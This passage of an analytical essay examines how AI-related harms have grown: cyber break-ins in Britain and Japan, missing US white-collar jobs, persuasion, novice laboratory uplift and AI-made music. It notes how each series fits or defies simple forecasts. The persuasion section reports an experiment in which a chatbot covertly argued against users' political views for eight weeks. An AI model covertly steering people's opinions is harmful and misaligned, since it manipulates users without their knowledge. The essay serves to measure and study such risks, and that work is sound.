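Greater use of AI seems to explain the rise better than a new kind of attack. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses were new and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It attributes the lower cost largely to freely available tools, used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the NCSC has not seen AI enable a new class of attack in any real incident. Attackers mostly found more organisations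 that had neglected basic protection, and found them sooner. This suggests that diffusion and weak adaptation are the main causes, and that the newest models' abilities have mattered less so far.

There is little data on how quickly the tools spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a security firm that found them on 8,105 internet-connected computers. Calculating a growth rate would require at least two counts, and some of those computers may belong to legitimate testers.

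If attackers rely on open models, harm should follow the best models' abilities after a delay. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind on cybersecurity tasks, and it has since measured a smaller gap. A six-month delay after GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 would end in March 2027. But AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps.

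### Japan's surge in October

Japan has the clearest sudden increase. Its Personal Information Protection Commission counts businesses' reports of unauthorized access to their systems. The monthly figures below come from Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*, and the spring total is calculated from the overall count of 2,094 in *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com.

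| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The Commission received fewer than 200 reports a month in spring. A straight line from the spring average through September's figure predicts 173 reports for the first 16 days of October, and an exponential predicts 180. The actual number was almost five times either forecast. Using the exponential would have barely reduced the error, which came from a change that neither curve accounted for.

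Part of the jump may come from how the Commission counts. When attackers break into one cloud provider, many of its customers may each file a report, so 830 reports could represent far fewer attacks. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, and publicity about attacks probably led more of them to look for breaches. The figures are preliminary and exclude financial and telecommunications firms. *Double Trouble* says only that people think AI helped with many of the breaches.

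Japan's MM Research Institute recorded 193 cyber incidents in October, 2.4 times as many as in September, according to TRT Haber's Turkish summary of a *Financial Times* story. The Commission's daily rate rose fivefold. Since two separate counts rose sharply, a real increase seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

In the same story, the analyst David Gibson says Japan had about half as many reported attacks per person as the United States from January to September. Japan had 43% more in October and 47% more in preliminary November data, which suggests that the October figure was not just a brief spike. Attackers can use the same AI models against either country, so better models alone cannot explain why Japan overtook the United States. Japanese companies may have been easier targets, or reporting may have changed more there.

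Broader totals can hide such a surge. Jiji Press's *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* reports that breaches of all kinds fell from 21,007 to 19,417 in the year to March 2026. Many were mistakes, such as a hospital giving documents to the wrong person. Break-ins could double without raising that total if clerical errors fell slightly.

Incident counts can also miss changes in the amount of damage. *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports 1,164 incidents in the first quarter of 2026, barely more than in the previous quarter, but a 76% rise in direct financial losses. One severe attack can do more damage than thousands of small ones. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover directly lost more than $260 million in a 2025 attack. A single loss of that size could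 make a country's yearly losses jump even if the number of attacks rose smoothly.

### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

Estimates of AI's effect on American jobs differ widely because they measure different things. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

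The 1.5 million figure comes from extending a trend. If white-collar employment was on trend in April 2023, about 800,000 of the missing jobs are predicted growth that never happened. A trend fitted to different years, or adjusted for an ageing workforce, could give a noticeably different number.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than a million people in an ordinary month. The two estimates are compatible because Burning Glass and RAISE US attribute the gap to people companies never hired, who don't appear in a count of layoffs. Goldman's figure also depends on what companies choose to say. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since investors may prefer that explanation to weak sales, and others may avoid mentioning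 AI.

Unemployment was 4.0% in November, as HRD America reports in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That rules out mass unemployment, but not a large loss of white-collar jobs. A graduate who takes a job in a restaurant or stays at university does not count as unemployed. Even if all 1.5 million people were looking for work, they would account for less than one percentage point of the rate.

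The cause is in dispute, and the paper that gives the 1.5 million estimate describes AI as only a possible one. AI is unlikely to have started the decline. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old, its time horizon was about five minutes, and few companies had reorganised around it. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic are more plausible explanations for the first year or two. AI could have become more important later, but the two phases can't be separated using a total for the whole period.

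Even if AI had caused the entire decline, that would be only about 17,000 jobs a month on average, over a period in which the best time horizon grew more than a hundredfold. Job losses have not been proportional to the time horizon. They might be roughly proportional to gains on the ECI, which has risen by a similar number of points each year recently. The AI boom has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would imply. That exceeds the count of AI layoffs, though laid-off graphic designers cannot easily become electricians.

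### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was already more persuasive than both debate champions and professional canvassers. Whether AI changes many people's political views depends on how they encounter it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

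So an AI that can win an argument had little influence when it had to wait for the subject to come up. Multiplying the 21-point effect by the number of chatbot users would overestimate this kind of covert influence about 21-fold. A one-point shift could still matter if a popular chatbot produced it across a whole electorate and it carried over into votes. Neither experiment can show whether harm from persuasion is growing, because neither repeated the same test with successive generations of AI.

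### Biology

The concern in biology is that AI could help untrained people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, including work towards a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

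A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a real effect if few people finish in either group. Suppose 5% of novices complete the tasks without AI and 10% with it. In two groups of about 76, that is roughly four people against eight, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not make laboratory work easy for most beginners, but weaker evidence that they made no difference to the most capable few.

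The models tested are also old by now. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, the time horizon has doubled about four times since mid-2025, a sixteenfold increase. Longer time horizons on software tasks do not necessarily mean better advice for laboratory work, where beginners also need hands-on practice. But if the risk has a threshold, a null result below that threshold cannot show how far away it is.

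### AI-made music

The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams.

Most of those streams may not involve a listener. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. Typically, someone uses software to play a track repeatedly and collect royalties. If that share still applied, people listening to AI music would account for only 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

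AI music's share of streams is smaller than its share of uploads partly because uploads are all new tracks, while streams include decades of older music. Even popular new songs would have a smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer also labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. A service that promoted them might have a much larger audience for AI music, and musicians there might lose more income.

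Here, cheap production multiplied the supply of tracks, but the damage to musicians did not grow to match, because listeners' time is limited and a company controls which tracks they see. The work of detecting and filtering tracks, however, probably grows with the number of uploads. Forecasts of musicians' royalties and Deezer's moderation costs would therefore need different damage functions, even though both start from the same 90,000 tracks.

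### Comparing the shapes

| Kind of harm | What the figures record | Closest shape |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cyber incidents in Britain | 89, 204 and 80 a year | A rise, then a fall |
| Break-ins reported in Japan | From 10 to 52 a day within weeks | A step |
| White-collar jobs in the United States | About 700,000 fewer in three and a half years | Gradual, with the cause in dispute |
| Covert political persuasion | A shift of 1 point in eight weeks | Unknown, from one experiment |
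| Laboratory help to novices | No significant effect | Unknown, from one experiment |
| AI music on Deezer | Over half of uploads on peak days, 1–3% of streams | Large supply, small audience |

None of these harms visibly rose in proportion to the time horizon. Linear extrapolation overestimated serious incidents in Britain by a factor of four and underestimated reports in Japan by a factor of almost five. Replacing it with an exponential would have made the British forecast worse and the Japanese one only marginally better.

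The Japanese series is too short to show what kind of change happened. If the rise in October was permanent, reports should continue at about 1,600 a month. If it was temporary, they should fall back towards 300, and if they kept growing fivefold every month, there would be about 8,000 in November. The comparison with the United States makes a return to the old level less likely, but it also depends on American figures.

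The reported number of AI-assisted attacks can change even when the actual number stays the same. Suppose a country has 1,000 attacks a month and half involve AI, but investigators recognise only 20% of those. They would report 100 AI-assisted attacks. If better training raised their recognition rate to 60%, they would report 300, and a chart would show AI-assisted attacks tripling. Employer surveys and companies' explanations for layoffs have the same weakness, because public attention to AI affects the answers.

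Rare disasters pose a different problem because a short record may contain none. Suppose nobody has used AI to carry out a biological attack in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. If such attacks happened independently at a constant average rate, four years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year, or three attacks every four years. Even that weak limit assumes the risk stayed the same while AI improved.
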